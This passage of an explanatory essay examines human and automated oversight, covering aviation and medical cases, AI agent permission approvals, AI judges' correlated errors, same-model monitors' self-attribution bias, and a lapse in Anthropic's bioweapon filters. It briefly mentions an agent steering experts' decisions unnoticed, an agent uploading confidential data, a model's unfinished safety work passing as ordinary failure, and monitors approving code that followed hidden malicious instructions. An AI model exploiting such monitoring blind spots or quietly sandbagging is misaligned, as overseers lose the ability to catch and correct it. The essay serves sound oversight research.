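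- The stall warning went silent when the measured speed became very low, because the software rejected the data as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning came back.

The pilot could have learned exactly the wrong lesson from that last fault. The pilots' actions turned a brief instrument failure into a stall, but their employer and the manufacturer had left them to handle such a failure for the first time at night, over an ocean, with misleading signals. According to the BEA's findings, the pilots had never practised the skill they needed, so the accident is not quite the case of deskilling that people often cite it as.

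### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road ahead of the car, away from any crosswalk. The automation gave no warning that it was failing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence in its 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier path, so it could not predict where she was going. It was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to avoid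 braking hard for false alarms. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit and killed her.

The operator had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause.

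The NTSB also found that Uber had made such a failure likely. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The contributing causes listed by the NTSB included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency.

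The Uber operator chose to use her phone, which the company's rules forbade. But watching a car drive correctly for an hour is close to Mackworth's clock test, and the car was reliable enough to discourage checking. A company that relies on people to catch a once-in-a-career fault in that setting should expect some of them to miss it. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

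After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and began to monitor them in real time.

### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents have a job similar to the Tempe operator's, but with lower stakes. Claude Code used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August, and interprets such a high rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex.

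Users who approve almost every request may well be reviewing carelessly, but the approval rate can't prove it, because careful users also approve most requests when almost all of them are safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user refuses all ten, along with 20 harmless ones she doesn't want. A careless user refuses 30 at random and misses nearly all of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests.

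Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are clearly willing to say no. But people can reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, and they seldom have such a preference about a routine command. The gap between the 3% rejection rate for commands and the 39% rate for plans may depend as much on what people are asked to approve as on how carefully they review it.

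The approval rate also leaves out every command that users have arranged not to be asked about. By June, nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed any shell command, or a practically equivalent rule. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Users who make these arrangements are probably not the most careful ones.

A better test is whether people refuse a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

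That miss rate is far higher than in any of the laboratory studies above. The decline over the session looks like Mackworth's, but each tester had seen an unbroken run of safe requests, so rarity and growing trust in the agent could have produced the same pattern. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. But 13.6% is so low that human review would look weak even if the bias were large.

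The design is largely to blame. Anthropic notes that the requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Parasuraman's participants did worst under that arrangement.

The specialists who review flags at AI companies work under different conditions, and their miss rate could be much lower, but nobody outside the companies can tell. Pistillo and colleagues point out that testers have planted faults to measure the companies' automated monitors, but that no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

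### When the agent gives advice

An agent's user may also have to judge work that isn't clearly right or wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts decide for themselves in such cases. Fifty professionals in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advice programme helped the cooperative's farms, then recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. The task took about an hour, according to KIberblick's German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

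The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about decided which option the agent would favour. The agent argued for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and was told to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

They went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Somebody who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time by luck, so 86% agreement means that the coin settled roughly 72% of the choices, and the analysts settled the other 28%. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language report, breaks the figure down by choice:

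| Choice | Went with the agent |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare farms | 82% |
| Which farms to include | 81% |

None of these people missed a fault, because neither option was wrong. Accepting a colleague's suggestion does little harm when both answers are acceptable, and some analysts may have done so knowingly. But indifference can't explain the whole result. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, analysts who had already expressed a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

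The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not, but the group was so small that the gap could be due to chance. By then the analysts had a numerical estimate to compare with a threshold, but the agent had helped to shape that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips alone, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would have missed the agent's earlier influence on the estimate.

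Asking the analysts would not have helped much either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The experiment has limits besides its size. The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure their effect. They registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. The cooperative was fictional, so nothing real depended on it. The agent may also have done some good. Six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. But Mediafax adds that the 11 were less experienced on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors.

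This result matters for oversight because a second opinion is valuable only if it is independent. If a company's researchers approve an agent's experimental design after hearing only the agent's case for it, their approval may just repeat the agent's judgement.

### Whether laboratory results apply to trained people

Critics of this research reasonably question its use of clock tests and student volunteers. Watching a pointer on a blank dial is duller than nearly any job, and professionals have training and a reputation to protect. The evidence from working professionals is mixed and varies by mechanism.

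The objection is strongest for declining attention. In a British trial of more than a million women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published in 2016, two specialists read each woman's breast X-rays. For half the batches, the second specialist read the X-rays in a different order from the first, so that the two would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's images. Changing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found, and detection did not fall as a batch went on. The batches were short, typically about 35 women, and the readers could work at their own pace, whereas Mackworth's servicemen had to watch the clock for long periods and could not control its pace.

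Experts also seem to miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 known cancer cases into the normal workload of a US breast-screening clinic over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same cases in a set where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

Experience reduces over-reliance on a machine but does not eliminate it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the ratings were right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When the ratings were wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professionals in which the six most skilled became significantly less likely to detect difficult cancers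 when they used software to help them.

The same article describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices of houses. The false prices influenced the valuations of experienced estate agents as much as those of students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property itself. This resembles what happened to the 50 analysts, and it is a reason not to accept an expert's assurance that the machine did not influence them.

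Trained crews catch many faults that a novice would miss, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that training brings their miss rate close to zero.

### Remedies with measured benefits

Breaks help when the work is monotonous and the worker can't control its pace. In Mackworth's tests, men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline in detection. EU rules limit airport screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review. That limit may be stricter than necessary, since Buser and colleagues found in 2020 that professional screeners could work for an hour without detecting fewer prohibited items. A company could find the right limit for its own reviewers by comparing their miss rates early and late in a session.

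If reviewers miss faults because the faults are rare, a rest won't fix the problem, since faults will be just as rare afterwards. Planting known faults among the real items makes faults more common and lets you measure how many the reviewers catch.

Doing the job by hand from time to time improves both monitoring and skill. In a 1996 experiment with the same kind of flight simulator, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave participants manual control of the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and these participants later detected more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice predicted their precision better than total experience did. Pilots who like flying by hand may both practise more and fly better, so the study can't show exactly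 how much an hour's practice helps. Casner's results suggest that the practice should include diagnosis as well as handling. For the retailer's supervisor, that would mean answering some customers' questions from the policy documents herself, without first reading the assistant's answer.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience failures of a diagnostic aid during training and only told the others that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

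People also rely less on a machine's answer when they make up their own minds before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, with 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. Taken together, the three methods reduced the share of wrong AI suggestions that people accepted, compared with just showing them the AI's explanation. People liked these designs least, which may be why few products use them.

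The method can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing an AI's findings agreed with the AI less often than those who didn't, whether it was right or wrong. So the method suits work where an independent view matters more than reaching agreement quickly, such as approving an experimental design.

The 86% experiment provides weak evidence for the same idea. Analysts who had already taken a side kept it 40% of the time when the agent disagreed, while analysts overall went against the agent only 14% of the time. But the experiment didn't assign those analysts to decide first, so they may have just held firmer views. A company could test the idea properly by having half its researchers write down their four choices before they open the agent.

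Having people write down their judgment in advance could not work for permission requests, because nobody can judge a command they haven't seen, and few people would write down a judgment 100 times a day. To get real scrutiny, a developer has to ask for permission far less often, and only for actions that could do serious harm.

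## Where automated review has replaced human review

When reviewers miss too many faults, an operator can add a second reviewer or let software take over some of the work. Hospitals, laboratories and airlines have tried or studied both. A second reviewer adds more when they miss few faults and when those faults differ from the ones the first reviewer misses.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and an objection from either is enough to stop an item. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation *r* and each reviewer has a miss rate *m*, the share of faults that both miss is

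*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss | Chance that the second catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still catches almost half of the faults the first one misses. But an operator who assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would expect 1% of faults to get through, when the true figure was more than 5%.

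The calculation also assumes that both reviewers see every item. The retailer's supervisor sees only what the monitor has flagged, so she removes false alarms but can't catch anything the monitor missed.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Monitors from different companies may make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time on one standard set. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

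Choosing a second judge from another company made little difference to how correlated the judges' errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. For much weaker models that anyone can download, the correlation with the leading models was only 0.07. Adding five of these weaker models to six leading ones doubled the evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

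The weak models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On the standard set, the majority vote of all eleven models was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the 93.3% for the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set about safety, where those three were individually right only 71% of the time, the vote of all eleven was more accurate than the vote of the three, 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Some of the errors the models shared may be mistakes in the labels, which would matter most for judges that are rarely wrong.

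*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, their remaining errors may overlap more.

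A different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Monitoring an agent with its own model

Suppose the coding agent from the earlier example uploaded the confidential log because it mistook the public website for an internal tool. A monitor built from the same model may make the same mistake when it reads the transcript. For faults like this, the correlation between the agent's errors and the monitor's is close to 1, and the monitor adds almost nothing. But a fresh copy of the model could easily notice a slip that the agent made late in a long session.

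Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random seed. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in that test. Sharing a base model therefore raised the correlation, though it stayed below the 0.56 between the three leading models from different companies.

The way a developer presents the agent's action to the monitor also affects the monitor's judgment. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where the action took place. In the follow-up, models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the follow-up. In one test,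 the follow-up format made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files.

In another test, models rated software patches they had just written. Their ratings would have ranked a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time when given in a new conversation, and 92% of the time when given in a follow-up in the same conversation. A same-model monitor can therefore be quite good if the developer starts it in a fresh conversation. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, so a developer who tests the monitor only on stored examples from other sources could overestimate how well it works.

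### Mammograms

European breast-screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, while software identified which ones needed a second reading and marked suspicious areas on the images.

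The figures in the table come from two reports on the trial: Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
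| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in the rate of false positives. These results don't settle whether the new arrangement is safe, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the AI group could have missed others that were more dangerous. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the readers missed.

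The researchers used a non-inferiority test to check whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 20%. At the standard group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women, so choosing the margin is partly a judgement about how much harm people would accept to save work.

The interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end was below the trial's limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

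Interval cancers are so rare that more than 100,000 women were barely enough to test a 20% margin. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. If there had been 93 in each, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.33 and the test would have failed, even though the two methods had performed equally well.

Screening ended in December 2022, but Gommers and colleagues did not publish the final result until January 2026. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women provided an earlier safeguard. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, evidence that detection had not declined.

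MASAI supports replacing most second readings with this software in a programme like Sweden's. It had no group without radiologists, so it can't support removing the first reader as well.

### Laboratory results

Medical laboratories let software release many results that no person has looked at, a practice called autoverification or autovalidation. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese laboratory group whose software checked 1.1 million test results a day. The software automatically released about 80,000 reports a day, roughly 28% of all reports.

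The software applies fixed rules. Suppose a blood sample gives a result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The software might check that:

- the analyser passed its quality control and reported no errors;
- the sample was not contaminated by burst red blood cells;
- the value is within a set range;
- the value is close enough to the patient's previous one.

The last rule is called a delta check. A person's creatinine level usually varies much less over time than levels vary between people, so a sudden jump may mean that somebody mixed up two samples. If a result fails any rule, a person reviews it. A guide for Croatian laboratories, *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025), also reserves critical values, which are results that call for urgent medical attention, for human review. Software also can't release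 a result without the patient's age and sex.

The share of results released automatically varies with the tests and the rules. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports that 75% of 57,488 thyroid specimens passed in three months. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, more than 90% of the results for each blood-clotting test passed, but only about 79% of whole samples did, because one failed test holds back the whole sample.

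Jin and colleagues programmed the software to switch from human to automatic release. At first, technicians review every report, and the software counts the reports that it would have passed and the technician leaves unchanged. Automatic release starts only when the count reaches a target, such as 3,000 or 5,000. If a technician corrects a report that the software had passed, and the cause is a bad or missing rule, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops for that test.

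They first checked that each rule worked. Of 833 rules for 30 kinds of test, 51 failed and had to be removed. Human error caused nearly two-thirds of the failures. For example, somebody had typed a letter in the wrong case, so the rule never gave a warning. The rules for six of the 30 tests then proved incomplete. One laboratory had set the acceptable range for urea too wide, and another had no rule about what time of day staff should take a cortisol sample.

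The count is a demanding check, but it has limits. By the rule of three, 3,000 reports without a correction are still consistent with an error rate of one in 1,000. The technician also sees the software's green mark during the review and may look less carefully as a result. A stricter Chinese standard specifies checking for at least three months or 50,000 reports before automatic release, and a new check every year on at least 5,000 reports or over ten working days. Rimac and colleagues likewise recommend a check at least once a year at first, and after any change to the rules or the analysis.

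Some evidence for these systems is weaker than it looks. In a trial run of the thyroid system, two senior technologists rechecked a random 151 of the 4,540 results the system had passed and found no errors. With a sample that small, up to 2% of passed results could still have been wrong, or about 860 of the 43,224 it passed in the next three months. Jin and colleagues report that their software released more than 3.5 million reports without a clinical complaint, but a doctor has no reason to complain about a wrong result that looks plausible.

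### Cervical slides

In a Pap test, a technician searches a slide of cells from the cervix for signs of cancer or its early stages. Most slides are normal, and the rest may have only a few abnormal cells. In the 1990s, the US company NeoPath developed AutoPap, a machine that scored slides by how likely they were to be abnormal.

AutoPap started as a second reader of slides that technicians had already judged negative. NeoPath then asked for permission to use it as the first reader and to clear some slides without human review. An FDA advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the company later submitted new data from about 31,500 slides. The FDA approved the new use in 1998. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that in a study at five laboratories, AutoPap was more accurate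 overall than existing practice and reduced both missed cases and false alarms.

The machine could clear up to 25% of slides without human review. People read all the others, and the machine picked at least 15% of all slides for a second human reading. Laboratories had to keep slides they considered high-risk out of the system. US rules already required laboratories to reread at least 10% of the slides that technicians had judged negative, including some chosen at random. Rereading the machine's selections should find more missed cases, while rereading the random ones shows how many the laboratory misses overall.

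Software can also select the parts of each slide for a technician to examine, without clearing any slides itself. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared this assisted reading with ordinary reading in a randomised trial in Manchester. Assisted reading was faster but about 8% less sensitive. Because of this loss and uncertainty over cost-effectiveness, *MAVARIC* concluded that introducing it was not yet justified.

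The trial also examined the slides that AutoPap's successor classed as needing no human reading, which made up 20% to 25% of the total according to the trial's ISRCTN registration. If laboratories had cleared these slides without human reading, and only in routine screening, they would have missed less than 1% of the serious abnormalities.

One likely reason software did better alone than with a person is the order of the work. In assisted reading, the technician mostly sees what the software has selected, so an abnormal cell goes undetected if either of them misses it. Software that clears slides on its own can also miss abnormal cells, but only on the slides that looked safest, and the technician gave the rest a full reading.

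Newer software may now help people read cervical samples, reversing earlier findings on AI assistance. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes a randomised multicentre trial in which readers with AI assistance were more sensitive than readers with a microscope alone, with similar specificity and much less reading time. A result for one version of a system, good or bad, is weak evidence about a version built on different technology.

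### One pilot awake in the cruise

Airlines must have at least two pilots at work on large passenger aircraft, so they carry extra pilots on long flights to let the others rest. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one of two pilots sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone with more automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at work.

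*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a review of earlier work, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments in which one pilot rested for up to 150 minutes. It concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety.

One difficulty was noticing when the only pilot on duty was unwell. In a 1971 simulation, a second pilot noticed subtle signs of incapacity after an average of 90 seconds, and always within four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacity. Tracking the pilot's use of the controls doesn't help much either, since a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods in the cruise. If a cabin attendant looked in every 15 minutes, the average delay would be 7.5 minutes, five times as long as with a second pilot, and cargo flights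 have no cabin crew.

The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot who was alone during a medical emergency made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues thought software could cross-check some predictable tasks but not every decision. In the other experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

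The sleeping pilot is available as a backup, but not immediately, because people can be confused for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has only about 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up and understand the situation in that time.

More encouragingly, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Airlines can already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes under certain conditions. The researchers could not assess how well the manufacturers' planned systems would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details.

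The study found that supporters of flying with one pilot awake had not shown it to be safe enough. It did not prove the practice unsafe, but regulators put the burden of proof on its supporters. EASA agreed, and will now concentrate on using new cockpit technology in flights with two pilots. Any later proposal to remove one pilot will depend on data from those flights. AutoPap and the laboratory software also worked alongside people first, and replaced them later.

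| Case | What software replaced | Evidence | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Most second readings | Randomised trial with a 20% margin | Read every examination at least once |
| Laboratory results | Review of results that pass every rule | Agreement with technicians on thousands of reports | Write the rules, review all other results |
| Cervical slides (AutoPap) | All reading of up to 25% of slides | Comparison with existing practice at five laboratories | Read the other slides, some of them twice |
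| Cruise flight | Nothing so far | Equivalent safety, which nobody has demonstrated | Keep two pilots on duty |

### When people and AI work together

Many developers hope to combine people and software rather than choose between them. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments on such combinations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were largest in tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

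The results also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This is because a person who overrides software in, say, 10% of cases improves the results only if they are right more often than the software in those cases, and people are often poor at telling when they are more likely to be right.

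In MASAI and the 2026 cytology trial, both conducted in routine medical work, people with AI did better than people without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* also finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. These results agree with the first half of the 2024 finding but don't test the second half, because neither trial measured how the software would have done alone.

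MASAI suggests a better way to combine automated and human review. Its software selected which examinations a second radiologist would read, which directed human effort to where it was most useful. A person who has to approve or reject each of the software's answers has a harder job.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI now outperforms people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a person to approve decisions will lower accuracy more often than it did then.

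### How far the conditions hold for AI agents

In the three cases where software replaced human review, the task was narrow. A rule for creatinine, for example, only has to judge creatinine. A monitor for a general-purpose agent has to recognise faults in many kinds of work, such as repairing a data job or drafting a contract, and no single trial could cover them all. But a developer can pick out narrow questions, such as whether a command sends a file outside the company or whether a refund exceeds the price of the order, and test the automatic answer to each one separately.

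People could also find out later whether the software had been right. Missed cancers are usually discovered, even if it takes two years. Some agent faults also become obvious, as when a program crashes or a customer complains. Others, like GPT-6 Astra's unfinished safety research, can be mistaken for ordinary failure.

A margin is hard to set without knowing how well people do the job now, and no AI company has published a test of its human reviewers. Suppose a developer found that its reviewers missed 20% of serious faults and was willing to accept a monitor that missed up to 25%. The developer would need to test both the reviewers and the monitor on about 1,100 faults to have a 90% chance of passing a monitor as good as the reviewers and only a 5% chance of passing one that missed 25%. If ten transcripts in a million contain a serious fault, finding 1,100 faults would mean searching 110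 million transcripts. A trial with known, inserted faults is far more practical.

Cytology laboratories excluded high-risk slides before automated review. The risk of an agent's session is hard to judge from the original request, because the session can begin as a routine repair and end with an upload of confidential data. The agent's access is a better guide. An agent that can only read public documents can do much less damage than one that can send files or money, whatever someone asks it to do. A developer could reasonably let software alone review the first kind of session well before doing so for the second.

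Agent deployments are least able to meet the condition that human review can resume if the monitor fails. When a rule fails in Jin's laboratories, technicians resume reviewing that test, because they still work there reviewing other reports. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of at least 50 million agent transcripts a week, so no group of reviewers could take over if the monitor failed. The developer would instead have to pause agents or withdraw their permissions until the monitor was reliable again. This works only if the developer can tolerate the interruption. Otherwise it will be under pressure to keep running agents with a monitor it knows is faulty.

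### The case against relying on people

A fair objection is that these conditions hold software to a standard that human review has never met. In MASAI, two radiologists read each mammogram and still missed about a quarter of the cancers. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a planted dangerous command. If people miss 40% of faults and a monitor misses 20%, keeping people in charge until the monitor is nearly perfect doubles the faults missed in the meantime. Software also applies the same criteria at the end of a shift as at the beginning.

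The objection is right that a monitor should have to beat the measured miss rate of the people it would replace. An operator that has never measured that rate can't claim that human review is the safe choice. For approving routine commands, human review already looks weaker than automated review.

An average miss rate doesn't show whether a reviewer keeps missing the same kind of fault. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in five sessions, and a person with a 40% miss rate reads all five. If the misses are independent, the person will miss the mistake in all five sessions about 1% of the time. A monitor that misses 20% of faults overall may miss this kind every time, and so will every other copy of it. People also consistently miss some kinds of faults, but these tend to differ from person to person.

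The formula for two reviewers shows how valuable this difference can be. If a monitor misses 10% of faults, adding a second monitor with the same miss rate and an error correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5% of faults undetected. Adding a person who misses 40% of faults, but whose errors are independent of the monitor's, leaves 4%. A person with independent errors could miss 55% of faults and still add as much as the second monitor.

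A person who missed 86%, like the testers, would leave 8.6% undetected, so the second monitor would be the better choice. The person's errors also have to be independent of the monitor's, which is unlikely if the screen shows the monitor's verdict first. A person can read only a small share of what a monitor can, so a developer would get the most from a few reviewers who judge the riskiest sessions before seeing the monitor's verdict.

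## Testing whether the monitor itself works

A monitor's miss rate applies only while the monitor is running. If the monitor raises no flags, the system may have no faults, or the monitor may have stopped working. A monitor that has stopped working without anyone noticing is an example of a hidden failure, which is a breakdown of a safeguard that goes unnoticed until someone tests or needs it.

Monitors for the rarest faults, which are often the worst ones, can stay broken the longest without anyone noticing. Suppose a monitor for serious security faults raises one flag every four weeks on average, and its operator thinks there is a 5% chance that it is broken. A working monitor would go four weeks without a flag 37% of the time, so four weeks without one raises the chance that it is broken only to about 12%. After 12 weeks without a flag, the chance is about 50%. The retailer's monitor normally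 raises about 575 flags a day, so somebody would notice within a day if it stopped.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic disclosed a hidden failure of this kind in August 2026. In May 2025 it had begun using classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have been hired.

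The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the logging of flags as well as the blocking, so a dangerous request would have gone through with no flag for anyone to review. Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were off, and the report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the biological risk in February from very low to low.

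After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations for harmful biological content.

| Result of the search | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| From anyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last row and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either legitimate research or harm. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), a French news report, gives the same figures.

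The search is reassuring but has limits. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the search could only cover transcripts Anthropic had kept. It examined what the contractors wrote, so it could have missed a harmless-looking question that received a dangerous answer. Sonnet 5 also has a miss rate, and neither The Next Web nor Clubic mentions staff reading unflagged conversations to estimate it. As with OpenAI's exercises, the red-teaming could supply an estimate if Anthropic knows which of those conversations contained harmful biological requests.

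Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that short conversations are that safe, since someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. The failure also led Anthropic to think it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

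Someone could have noticed the lack of flags earlier. The search flagged 440 transcripts, or about nine a week, excluding those from Anthropic's own teams. If the original filters had flagged requests at a similar rate, even one week without a flag would have been suspicious. But someone would have had to expect flags from those platforms to notice that they were missing.

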